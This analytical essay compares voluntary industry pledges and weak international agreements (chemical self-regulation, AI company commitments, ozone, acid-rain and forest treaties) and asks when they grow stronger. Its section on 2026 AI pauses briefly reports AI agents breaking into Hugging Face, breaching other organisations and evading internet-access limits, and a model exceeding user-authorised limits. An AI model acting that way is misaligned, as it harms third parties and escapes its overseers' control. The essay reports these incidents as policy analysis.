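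From 2005, the programme required members to get certificates from outside auditors. King had recommended something like this, and in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* he lists impartial checks among the features of effective programmes, along with pressure from campaigners or a threat of regulation. But *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents either. One possible reason is that the auditors certified management systems, which can be excellent even when the plans they carry out require little of the company.

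The nuclear industry seems to have done better. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice passed its findings to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Chemical companies faced no comparable threat if they ignored Responsible Care.

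### Early and late joiners

A climate programme for American power companies suggests that when a company joins can be a clue to its intentions. Under the Climate Challenge, companies signed agreements with the US Department of Energy to limit their greenhouse gas emissions by 2000. Each set its own target and could leave at any time without penalty. The industry wanted to show that regulation was unnecessary, and the department agreed that a successful programme might remove the need for it.

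*Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) covers 132 of these companies. Sixty-two joined at a launch ceremony in March 1995, 21 joined later, and 49 stayed out. Because companies chose whether to join, the researchers estimated how likely each was to do so and accounted for this when comparing emissions.

Early joiners cut their emissions more than companies that stayed out of the programme, but late joiners did not. Overall, participants' cuts did not differ significantly from those of non-participants.

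The programme may have contributed little even to the early joiners' success. These companies tended to operate in states whose members of Congress favoured environmental laws, and they had already invested more in pollution control. Late joiners had invested less than the companies that never joined. Late joiners may have signed up for the programme's good reputation, since campaigners had begun to criticise companies that stayed out. Nine months after the launch, a non-profit group put Virginia Power on a list of the country's worst polluters, partly because the company had not joined.

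### What AI companies have promised

AI companies have made three main sets of pledges to governments:

| Pledge | What companies promised | By when | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023; 16 companies by 2024 | Test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, guard model weights, label AI-made content, report publicly, and study harms such as bias | Immediately, until laws covered the same issues | Nobody |
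| Seoul commitments, May 2024; 16 companies at first | Publish a safety framework that defines intolerable risks, and stop developing or releasing a model if safeguards can't keep it below that level | February 2025 | Nobody, though anyone can read the frameworks |
| White House accord, September 2026; 6 companies | Set up internal controls, a team to test them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results | December 2026 and January 2027, under dates set later | An auditor that each company chooses |

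Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its owner's safeguards.

The first version of the 2023 commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that built a model that merely matched OpenAI's GPT-4 would have had no duties under it. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the commitments to cover models more powerful than each company's own previous best.

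The Seoul commitments were more demanding because they included a promise to stop. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed companies' safety policies in 2025, twenty companies had signed and METR could find published policies from twelve. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro that March before publishing any safety report on the model. Google said it was keeping them, and nobody was responsible for settling the dispute.

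### Scoring the pledges

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the 2023 commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence that each of the 16 companies had done what it promised. Two people scored every company separately, agreeing about 76 percent of the time, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53 percent:

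| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon and Meta | 67% each |
| The nine other companies that signed in 2023 | 37–53% |
| Apple, which signed in 2024 | 13% |

Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, with 11 of the 16 receiving zero. Wang and colleagues report the average score for this commitment as 17 percent in one place and 23 percent in another. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which receives zero in one version and full marks in the other.

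Companies scored highest, 92 percent on average, for labelling AI-made sound and images. But half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images, so most of that half got full marks without doing anything. All 16 also got a mark for joining a forum on safety standards because they belonged to the same government consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they were sharing private safety information with the government.

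These scores measure disclosure better than conduct. The companies had promised public reports on only one of the eight commitments, so a company with excellent security could score zero on security if it published nothing about it. A high score also doesn't show that the pledge changed what a company did. Every company described what its models could do, but companies might have done this anyway to advertise them.

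The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that signed two months later. This gap resembles the one between early and late joiners in the Climate Challenge and shares its weakness as evidence. The first group included most of the companies building the most advanced models, so the commitments probably matched what they were already doing.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* assesses whether companies' precautions are good enough for the danger. For the December 2025 edition, outside experts graded eight companies in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got grades in the D range. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of systems more capable than people.

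These grades depend heavily on the experts' views about how dangerous AI is. The institute is not neutral, since in 2023 it called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Some companies didn't answer its questionnaire. The two sets of results are compatible, because a company can do most of what it promised and still do far too little if the promises were small compared with the danger.

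### A withdrawn pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Instead, Anthropic promised to report regularly on risk and publish a plan for improving safety.

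Anthropic reasoned that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. Suppose the first company to build a very powerful system has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster if it is careful and 3 percent if it is careless. If a careful company and a careless one are equally likely to build it first, the overall risk is 2 percent. If the careful one drops out, the risk rises to 3 percent.

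This argument relies on two assumptions that could be wrong. The first is that the careful company stays careful while it races. If competition pushes its own risk up to 3 percent, staying in the race achieves nothing. The second is that its pause would have little influence on anyone else. If a pause had a better than even chance of making the other company equally careful, pausing would be safer.

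The newsletter Transformer called the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). A promise to pause matters most when competitors are close behind, and Anthropic no longer promised to pause in that situation. But the company announced the change openly. A company that wanted a shadow solution would have had good reason to keep the old promise in print and ignore it when a pause was due.

### The pauses of summer and autumn 2026

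Companies did pause a few months later:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test |
| 30 July | Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests |
| 18 August | OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models |
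| 31 August | Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks |
| 20–25 September | An OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access, and the company paused further training and use of tools by its most capable models |
| 28 September | The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

OpenAI and Anthropic described their August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026) and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) covers OpenAI's September pause.

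The incidents are the most likely cause, because each pause came within weeks of one. Anthropic's case also shows that a company can pause without a pledge to do so, since it had weakened its own six months earlier.

OpenAI's handling of one model is better evidence that pledges matter. Its voluntary Preparedness Framework defines a "critical" level of danger. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached this level in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not meet stricter controls. Without the framework, OpenAI might not have had a threshold to apply. But it applied the threshold less than a month after its agents had attacked another company, so it might have acted even without the framework, which may only have shaped its response.

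OpenAI's shelved release is the closest example of a pause caused by a test result. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within the limits its users had authorised. A similar pause when there had been no recent accident would be much stronger evidence that companies act on their own safety policies.

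Fear of lawsuits and regulators may also have contributed. A company whose software breaks into someone else's computers may have to pay for the damage. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating AI companies before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September, too late to explain the August pauses but early enough to influence the later decisions. Internal memos that mentioned legal advice or the investigation would help separate these causes.

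The pauses were real sacrifices, though fairly short. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. A company also has a commercial interest in stopping agents it can't control, so the pauses are little evidence of what it would give up to prevent a harm that fell entirely on others.

### Laws with penalties

Lawmakers have turned to penalties or audits with the EU AI Act, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The EU law requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, secure the models, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue. It can also order them to restrict or withdraw a model.

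The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents quickly, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The size of a fine strongly affects whether it deters a company. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. If it would lose $200 million by delaying a model for a month to finish safety tests, a New York fine would not deter it from releasing the model early, even if the fine were certain. The maximum EU fine would be $1.5 billion, so delaying would be cheaper if the company thought it had more than a 13 percent chance of paying that fine.

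Small fines can still be useful if they make companies produce evidence that courts, journalists and customers can use. This was the main argument for early reporting rules in the dispute over evidence for AI policy. But a law that requires companies to follow their own frameworks may not set a minimum standard for those frameworks. Under California's SB 53, for example, a company can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and explains why.

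Nobody can yet measure whether these laws work better than pledges, because the EU's power to fine developers is only months old and New York's law has not taken effect. Experience in the chemical and nuclear industries suggests looking at what happens after an auditor finds a problem. A company has a reason to fix the problem if a regulator can act on the audit, but may not if only the company sees the report.

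### What the accord has produced

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the accord has no penalties, puts no agency in charge of supervision, and sets no detailed standards for what the auditors must test. Trump called the arrangement "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

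By early December, the accord had produced a timetable. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to:

- form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December
- announce a process for internal controls by the same date
- have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027

They also said they would "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review their compliance.

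These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, since outsiders can see whether a company has hired an auditor. But a company could meet every deadline without making its models any safer, because the milestones, like the early Responsible Care codes, set requirements for procedures but not for results.

The accord also requires more change from some companies than from others. More than two weeks before the signing, Anthropic had promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI had said it would match this. Hiring an auditor may therefore be a smaller step for them than for Meta, Nvidia or xAI. To tell whether the accord requires more than the companies would have done anyway, one would have to know what each had already planned.

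The accord could still lead to firmer measures. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. A government task force that Trump announced on 4 October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities by about the start of February 2027.

The United States and China have promised each other even less. On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for discussing AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Talks alone don't limit what anyone may build. A working channel could still prevent a disaster if it stopped one government from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack, but it won't be properly tested until one of them has an embarrassing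 incident to report.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Gardiner worries that leaders neglect the future for the sake of the present. In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) argue nearly the opposite, that dramatic warnings about human extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, and from the question of who will share in its benefits.

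Critics are especially suspicious when warnings about human extinction come from people who run AI companies, who have a conflict of interest because they profit from the technology they are warning about. Expressing concern about extinction may also require very little of them. An executive can sign a statement about the end of humanity without changing anything the next day, but admitting that a hiring system discriminates against women means having to fix it.

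Jecker and colleagues also criticise longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. They argue that no one is wronged by never coming to exist, and that concern for distant generations can become an excuse for neglecting poor people today. They still think existential risk should be taken seriously alongside other problems.

One reply is that the case for preventing extinction doesn't depend on longtermism, as Shulman and Thornley's figures for living Americans suggest. There is also direct evidence against the claim that warnings about existential risk distract people from present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi describe experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about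 those risks but no less worried about present harms, which already concerned them more.

That result covers public opinion, and the charge may be more accurate for governments, which have limited time and staff. The companies' scores on the 2023 commitments don't show such a distraction. They averaged 55 percent for work on problems such as harm to privacy and children, and 35 percent for testing their models for dangerous abilities, but marks for the first kind of work were easy to get. Meta got a mark for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its services prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

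The 2026 accord gives Jecker and colleagues better support. Mondaq lists the dangers in the accord as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems. The list omits bias, privacy and child safety, which were all in the 2023 commitments. Fear of catastrophe may explain the omission, but the change of president in 2025 is at least as likely an explanation, since the Trump administration had opposed much of its predecessor's work on bias in AI.

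## Do weak first agreements grow stronger?

Defenders of Kyoto, the Pandemic Agreement and the White House accord on AI can all answer their critics by saying that a weak agreement is only the beginning. If a weak agreement makes a stronger one more likely, its weakness matters much less, and people who reject it may be throwing away the best chance of something better. But a strong treaty that follows a weak one doesn't prove that the weak one helped, because governments might have reached the strong treaty anyway, or even sooner, without the weak one.

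### Why an agreement might grow or get stuck

A weak agreement can make a stronger one easier to reach. Governments that meet regularly learn whether the others keep their word, and shared measurements can settle arguments about who is causing the harm. Companies that have invested in cleaner products want rules that force their rivals to do the same. As those products get cheaper, stricter rules cost less. If the agreement sets a date for revision, campaigners don't have to get the subject back onto the agenda.

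But the same agreement can also make a stronger one harder to reach. It can relieve the public pressure for something stronger, as the 1963 test ban did. Companies that built factories to meet a weak standard may oppose a stricter one that would make those factories worthless. Countries that joined because the rules required little can vote against stricter ones.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that cooperation usually ends up deeper if a few committed countries start and admit others later, as those others come to want deeper cooperation. Diplomats often start instead with a weak agreement that everyone can join, and hope that reluctant members will change their minds once inside.

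Suppose five countries would accept emission cuts of up to 50, 40, 30, 10 and 0 percent, and every member must agree to any common rule. If all five start together, they cut nothing. If the first three start alone, they can agree on 30 percent. The other two may join later if clean technology becomes cheaper or members restrict trade with outsiders. They then have to accept the 30 percent rule, because the same unanimity requirement lets any founder block a weaker one.

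A treaty that starts with few members leaves outsiders free to do as they like until they join. This is a serious drawback if a single outsider could cause the catastrophe, for example by releasing an engineered pathogen. The political scientist Michael Gilligan pointed out in 2004 that the conflict between wide membership and deep commitments largely disappears if a treaty can set different limits for different members. All five countries could then sign at once, with the keenest cutting by 50 percent and the most reluctant not cutting at all.

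### From Vienna to Montreal

The ozone treaties are the standard example of a weak agreement that grew stronger. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that shields people from ultraviolet light. In the early 1980s, each side in the negotiations proposed a rule that would have required almost nothing of itself. The United States, Canada and several Nordic countries wanted a worldwide ban on CFCs in spray cans, and most of them already had such a ban at home. The European Community wanted a cap on production capacity. It already had one, and its factories were running below capacity.

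The talks deadlocked, so the Vienna Convention of March 1985 required no cuts in CFCs. Governments promised to cooperate on research and share data, and they agreed in a separate resolution to keep negotiating about CFCs and aim for a protocol in 1987. Two months after the convention, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third.

| Year and place | What developed countries agreed to do |
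|---|---|
| 1985, Vienna | Research and share data, with no limits on CFCs |
| 1987, Montreal | Freeze CFC use at its 1986 level, then cut it by 20 percent from 1993 and 50 percent from 1998 |
| 1990, London | End CFC use by 2000 |
| 1992, Copenhagen | End it by 1996 |
| 2016, Kigali | In most cases, cut HFCs, substitutes that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate, by 85 percent by 2036 |

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries about ten more years to meet its original limits, and in 1990 governments set up a fund to pay those countries' extra costs. China and India joined the protocol soon afterwards. Morin, Laurens and colleagues (2025), in *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic*, count 19 changes to the protocol between 1990 and 2018, and 151 countries that joined after it came into force in 1989. Countries have phased out 98 percent of ozone-depleting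 substances, according to Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30 3 Reasons Why Environmental Treaties Consistently Fail*.

The Montreal Protocol's voting rule made it easier to tighten. A two-thirds majority can speed up the phase-out of a chemical the protocol already covers, and the decision binds even countries that voted against it. The protocol also banned imports of CFCs from countries outside it. Morin and colleagues cite research that found the ban gave several countries a reason to join, though other researchers dispute that finding.

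Industry also came to support regulation. DuPont, the world's largest maker of CFCs, had fought regulation for years, but in 1986 it accepted the need for international limits, and in 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. Morin and colleagues describe how companies that had lobbied against the protocol developed profitable substitutes and by the early 1990s were asking governments to strengthen it, which would give them a larger market.

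The Vienna Convention probably deserves only part of the credit. Because of it, negotiators were already meeting, with a target date, when alarming evidence arrived. But the United States had strong reasons to act without it. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal cuts would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The agency put the benefits at about $1.4 trillion even if no other country joined in, so the United States had little incentive to free-ride.

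The ozone treaties also weaken the case that buck-passing is inevitable. Scientists don't expect the Antarctic ozone hole to close until about 2066, so much of the benefit will go to people born after 1987. But voters were also worried about getting skin cancer themselves, and climate policy has rarely offered them such a cheap way to protect themselves.

### Acid rain in Europe

The Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution, which European and North American governments signed in 1979, also began without binding cuts. Sulphur from British and German power stations was falling as acid rain on Scandinavian lakes. Norway and Sweden wanted firm limits, but Britain and West Germany resisted. Members promised only to "endeavour to limit" air pollution and to reduce it gradually as far as possible.

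They also built up a shared network that tracked how much of each country's sulphur landed on the others. West Germany changed its position in 1982, after reports that its own forests were dying. In 1985, twenty-one countries signed a protocol that required them to cut sulphur emissions to 30 percent below 1980 levels by 1993. Britain, Poland and the United States stayed out, but couldn't stop the others from going ahead. A 1994 protocol gave each country its own target, based partly on how much acid the affected soils and lakes could tolerate, and Britain accepted a cut of 80 percent by 2010. Governments later added limits on other pollutants.

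So the European convention grew much as Downs and his colleagues recommend for membership and Gilligan recommends for targets. It is less clear that the early protocol did anything. Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova (2005) found that the countries that ratified it cut their emissions substantially, but that the protocol itself had no discernible effect. Many countries were already replacing coal with gas or nuclear power. The shared data may still have mattered by showing governments how much damage their neighbours were doing to them, but that influence would be hard to detect in emissions figures.

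### A forum without powers

Some institutions stay weak because their founders want them to. Radoslav Dimitrov, a political scientist who observed forest negotiations and interviewed delegates, calls them "empty institutions". In a 2020 article of that name, he argues that governments sometimes deliberately design institutions that won't deliver, either to hide the failure of their negotiations or to relieve pressure for action. Empty institutions are close to shadow solutions, except that Dimitrov's definition doesn't require the burden to fall on later generations.

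Dimitrov's main case in *Hostage to Norms* (2005) is the United Nations Forum on Forests. Governments failed to agree on a forest treaty at Rio in 1992, and two further rounds of talks up to 2000 produced more than 270 proposals for action but no treaty. Rather than give up, governments created a forum that he describes as "deliberately deprived of decision-making powers". He attributes this to a norm that governments should deal with environmental problems together, which made even countries that didn't want a treaty reluctant to be seen abandoning the issue.

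Later events fit his account. Down To Earth's *United Nations Forum on Forests fails to propose reforms* reports that by 2004, according to the forum's secretariat, most countries had not decided whether to carry out the agreed proposals. The forum was due for revision, because governments had said in 2000 that they would consider a mandate for a legal framework within five years. The European Union expected the 2005 session to be a turning point, but it ended without a negotiated outcome, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

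Delegates provisionally accepted four goals, including reversing the loss of forest cover. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–13 May 2022* (2022) adds that they agreed in principle to negotiate, "at some future date", the terms of reference for a voluntary instrument. Governments adopted such an instrument in 2007, but the forum still cannot bind anyone.

David Humphreys offers a different explanation in his book *LogJam*. According to CIFOR's *The UNFF set up to fail*, he thinks efforts like the forum are doomed without fundamental change in the international economic order, because trade and investment rules favour exploiting forests. This may explain why forests are hard to protect, but not why governments would create a forum with no powers. If they had sincerely tried to protect forests and failed because of markets, they would probably have given the forum some authority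 first.

Dimitrov's claim about intention is harder to establish for all the founders. Canada and several European countries wanted a treaty and may have accepted the forum as a way to keep the subject under discussion. Others, including the United States and Brazil, opposed a treaty. The forum could have been a first step for some governments and a substitute for action for others, and the second group could prevent a treaty just by withholding consent.

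### How often treaties grow

Ozone and forests are two cases out of hundreds. By 2015, governments had amended almost 16 percent of 647 environmental treaties concluded since 1945, according to *Dynamic environmental agreements and lower income countries* (Böhmelt, 2026). This figure understates growth because the study counts protocols as separate treaties, so the Vienna Convention, which grew through the Montreal Protocol, could appear unchanged.

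Morin and colleagues used the same treaties to study which ones grow. In their basic model, each additional provision that restricts trade is associated with about 23 percent more amendments and 15 percent more countries joining later. Provisions that free up trade have no clear link with either. The link with amendments appears only in treaties that include an amendment procedure, so giving companies a reason to want stricter rules may achieve little if governments have no agreed way to adopt them.

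These are correlations, and treaties that restrict trade may differ in other ways, such as covering products that customs officers can easily inspect. Morin and colleagues judged that about 90 percent of the 183 amendments they examined clearly or probably improved environmental governance, but the number of amendments is an imperfect measure of a treaty's strength. The 1946 whaling convention has had 70, many of which only reset catch limits, and whale populations kept collapsing for decades. The 1973 polar bear agreement has had none, yet it restricted hunting tightly from the start.

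Böhmelt looks at treaty members that might block change. He argues that poorer countries often have good reason to want stronger treaties, because environmental damage hits them hard, but that those dependent on polluting exports have reason to resist. Treaties with many such exporters should therefore be less likely to grow stronger, and he reports that trade has this effect. His argument suggests that dependence on polluting exports, rather than poverty itself, is the obstacle.

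Even when a weak agreement grows stronger, it can do so slowly. *The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* notes that WHO's members adopted a tobacco convention in 2003 and added a protocol against smuggling in 2012, which came into force only in 2018. A danger that could arrive within a few years may not leave time for a second agreement.

### Do treaties achieve what they intend?

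A treaty can grow on paper without changing anything else. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) examined how often treaties work. Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders that his team went through 24,096 records over ten years and found 224 statistical evaluations. They then combined the results of the 82 better ones.

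Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effects overall. In these fields, enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion, was the only design choice that seemed to help. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency did not. Poirier and Hoffman conclude in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

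This is a problem for pledge and review, which relies on transparency. Such agreements can do little. One example is a voluntary WHO code, adopted in 2010, that discourages rich countries from recruiting doctors and nurses from countries that are short of them. In *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment*, most interviewees in four rich countries said that the code had led to no significant change in policy or regulation after four years. Interviews after eleven months had produced much the same answer.

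Hoffman and colleagues published the plan for their synthesis in advance, in *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, and it already included comparisons by subject and by enforcement. This is a good reason to take the synthesis seriously, because it means they didn't choose these comparisons after seeing which ones gave striking results.

But it can't support a claim as broad as its title. Earth.Org describes it as an analysis of 250,000 agreements, but that is roughly how many treaties exist, and the better evaluations cover at most a few dozen. To combine studies on subjects ranging from child labour to pollution, the researchers also converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. An effect of 2 with a standard error of 1 scores 2, but with four times as much data, the standard error would fall to about 0.5 and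 the same effect would score 4. Trade researchers can often study thousands of pairs of countries, so trade treaties may score higher partly because the data are better.

The Montreal Protocol, like the Paris Agreement, also has almost no non-members to compare its members with, so a statistical synthesis can hardly measure its effect properly. Governments also don't add enforcement at random. They may accept penalties mainly where they already intend to comply, so compliance that came from the intention could be wrongly attributed to the penalties.

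Hoffman and colleagues also found larger effects when researchers measured from the signing of a treaty than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing change what governments regard as normal. Alternatively, governments may sign once they have already decided to change. Both explanations count mildly against the hope that a treaty will do more as its legal mechanisms start working.

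### When activists use an empty promise

Human rights treaties suggest another way a weak agreement could matter. *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), by Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui, studied government repression between 1976 and 1999. It found that ratifying these treaties often did not improve governments' behaviour and sometimes went with worse behaviour. But governments treated people better where citizens had more links to international non-governmental organisations. The paper calls this the "paradox of empty promises", in which governments sign for show and activists then use the standards they signed to put pressure on them.

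The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is a good example. The Soviet Union signed it mainly to secure recognition of Europe's post-war borders, and its human rights promises were not legally binding. Dissidents in Moscow and Prague soon set up groups to publicise violations of those promises. The authorities imprisoned many of them, but Western governments raised their cases at later conferences that the Final Act had provided for.

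The statistics are less conclusive than the story. Countries with many links to international organisations tend to be more open already, so activists may not have caused the better treatment. The finding that treaties are associated with worse behaviour is also doubtful. Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that monitors have become stricter, so the same conduct gets a worse rating than it once did. After he corrected for this, ratifying the torture convention was associated with better behaviour. Stricter monitoring could also explain some of the harm that Poirier and Hoffman report for the Convention on the Rights of the Child, though probably not the increase in child labour.

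Holding someone to an empty promise also requires people who can complain when it is broken. Political prisoners have families, lawyers and allies abroad who can do this, but future people have only those alive now who choose to act for them.

### Conditions for growth

The three environmental cases differ in who wanted stricter rules and whether reluctant countries could stop them:

| First agreement | Who pushed for stricter rules | Could reluctant countries stop the rest? | What followed |
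|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone, 1985 | The United States, worried voters and later the makers of substitutes | Rarely, since a two-thirds majority could tighten existing limits | An end to CFC use in rich countries by 1996 |
| European air pollution, 1979 | Countries downwind, and West Germany from 1982 | No, since the others could sign a protocol without them | Binding sulphur cuts from 1985 |
| Forests, 2000 | Canada, some European countries and campaigners | Yes, since decisions needed consensus | No binding limits |

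Weak agreements seem to have grown stronger when someone powerful stood to gain from stricter rules and the keener countries could bypass the reluctant ones. Falling costs helped, as in Hale's example of countries buying clean power, and so did evidence that showed governments how much their own countries were suffering. Setting a date for revision was not enough, since the forest forum had one and its agreement stayed weak.

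Three cases can't establish a rule, and the famous successes are a selected sample. People study the ozone treaties because they worked, and few write about agreements that were signed and forgotten. Suppose that 16 of 100 weak treaties grow stronger, and that 80 of the 100 hold regular meetings. If meetings make no difference, about 13 of the 16 successes will still have held them. Someone who studied only the successes could conclude that regular meetings make treaties grow, because they would miss the 67 treaties that held meetings and didn't grow.

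## How can a shadow solution be told from a genuine first step?

Weak agreements sometimes grow stronger, so weak terms don't prove that an agreement is a sham. The Vienna Convention of 1985 did not limit CFCs, but two and a half years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which did. Judging a new agreement therefore requires evidence that is available before its results are. Climate researchers have tried to get such evidence by grading governments' promises against their actions so far and by asking experts which promises they believe.

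### Grading climate promises

Rogelj, Fransen and colleagues, in *Credibility gap in net-zero climate targets leaves world at high risk* (2023), graded the net-zero targets of about three dozen countries. A country with such a target promises that by a certain year it will remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as it emits. The researchers asked three questions about each target:

- Is it legally binding?
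- Does the government have a credible plan for reaching it?
- Will its existing policies reduce emissions over the next decade?

The European Union met all three criteria and got the top grade, "higher confidence". About 90 percent of the net-zero targets got "lower" or "much lower". China and the United States both got "lower", according to Insurance Journal's *Most Nations Aiming for Net-Zero Fail to Meet Targets, Study Shows* (2023). Only 12 of 35 net-zero policies were legally binding, according to CarbonCopy's *World at high risk due to the credibility gap*.

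Rogelj and colleagues then estimated how much the world would warm if governments kept only the more believable promises:

| If governments carry out | Median estimate of warming this century |
|---|---|
| Only their current policies | 2.6°C |
| Those policies and the higher-confidence net-zero targets | 2.4°C |
| The lower-confidence targets too | 2.0°C |
| All net-zero targets | 1.9°C |
| All net-zero targets and all pledges for 2030 | 1.7°C |

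If governments kept every net-zero target, warming would be 0.7°C lower than under current policies, but the higher-confidence targets account for only 0.2°C of this. The other 0.5°C depends on promises that governments have given people little reason to believe.

Putting a target into law is not enough to make it a genuine first step. Australia has done so, but Insurance Journal lists it among the laggards. A low grade does not imply bad faith, however. Rogelj and colleagues point out that targets naturally come before the policies that achieve them, and that a government adds no ambition by promising something certain to happen. A low grade therefore means little in the year a target is announced, but it would be much more worrying ten years later.

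In *Determining the credibility of commitments in international climate policy*, Victor, Lumkowsky and Dannenberg (2022) asked more than 800 diplomats and scientists who had registered for UN climate conferences to rate how ambitious countries' Paris pledges were, given what each country could afford, and how credible they were. Europe came first on both measures, and the United States and Brazil came last for credibility, according to UC San Diego's *Will Paris Succeed?*.

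Countries that made bolder pledges to cut emissions also tended to make more credible ones. Theorists had warned of the opposite, since a small promise is easier to keep. The quality of a country's political institutions best explained its credibility rating, while the costs and benefits of cutting emissions were statistically unimportant.

The two methods give different results for China, which came second to Europe for credibility in the survey but got only a "lower" grade from Rogelj and colleagues. One likely reason is that the experts were rating China's Paris pledge, which covered the years to 2030, while Rogelj and colleagues were grading a target for 2060. UC San Diego also notes that many non-democracies have made less ambitious pledges, though it cites their administrative systems as another reason to expect compliance. A pledge can therefore be rated highly credible even if it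 requires little.

Expert opinion also goes out of date. Inside Climate News' *Is the Paris Agreement Working?* reports that the survey ended in 2020, during Trump's first term, and that Lumkowsky thought the United States might have scored higher under President Biden. The country has since left the agreement a second time, so the experts' doubts look justified.

### Eight signs

Neither method covers whether emissions would have fallen anyway or who suffers if a promise fails. A list of questions that could also apply to weapons, vaccines and AI needs to include both of these, along with several others.

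The most important sign is whether an agreement changes what would have happened without it, because an agreement that changes nothing can't reduce a risk. This sign is also the hardest to measure, as the studies of Kyoto show, and the evidence usually takes years. The other signs are useful mainly because people can check most of them sooner.

A commitment is more likely to be a genuine first step if some of its duties fall due while the people who signed it are still in office. *The Enduring Credibility Challenge of Long-Term Global Environmental Policy* (Sprinz and Tørstad, 2026) reviews research on "time inconsistency", in which the plan that looks best to a government today no longer looks best when it is time to carry it out. Suppose a government promises in 2026 to close its coal plants in 2040. It gets the praise now and leaves the government of 2040 to face the angry miners. A promise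 to close two plants by 2028 would be more convincing, even if it cut emissions by less.

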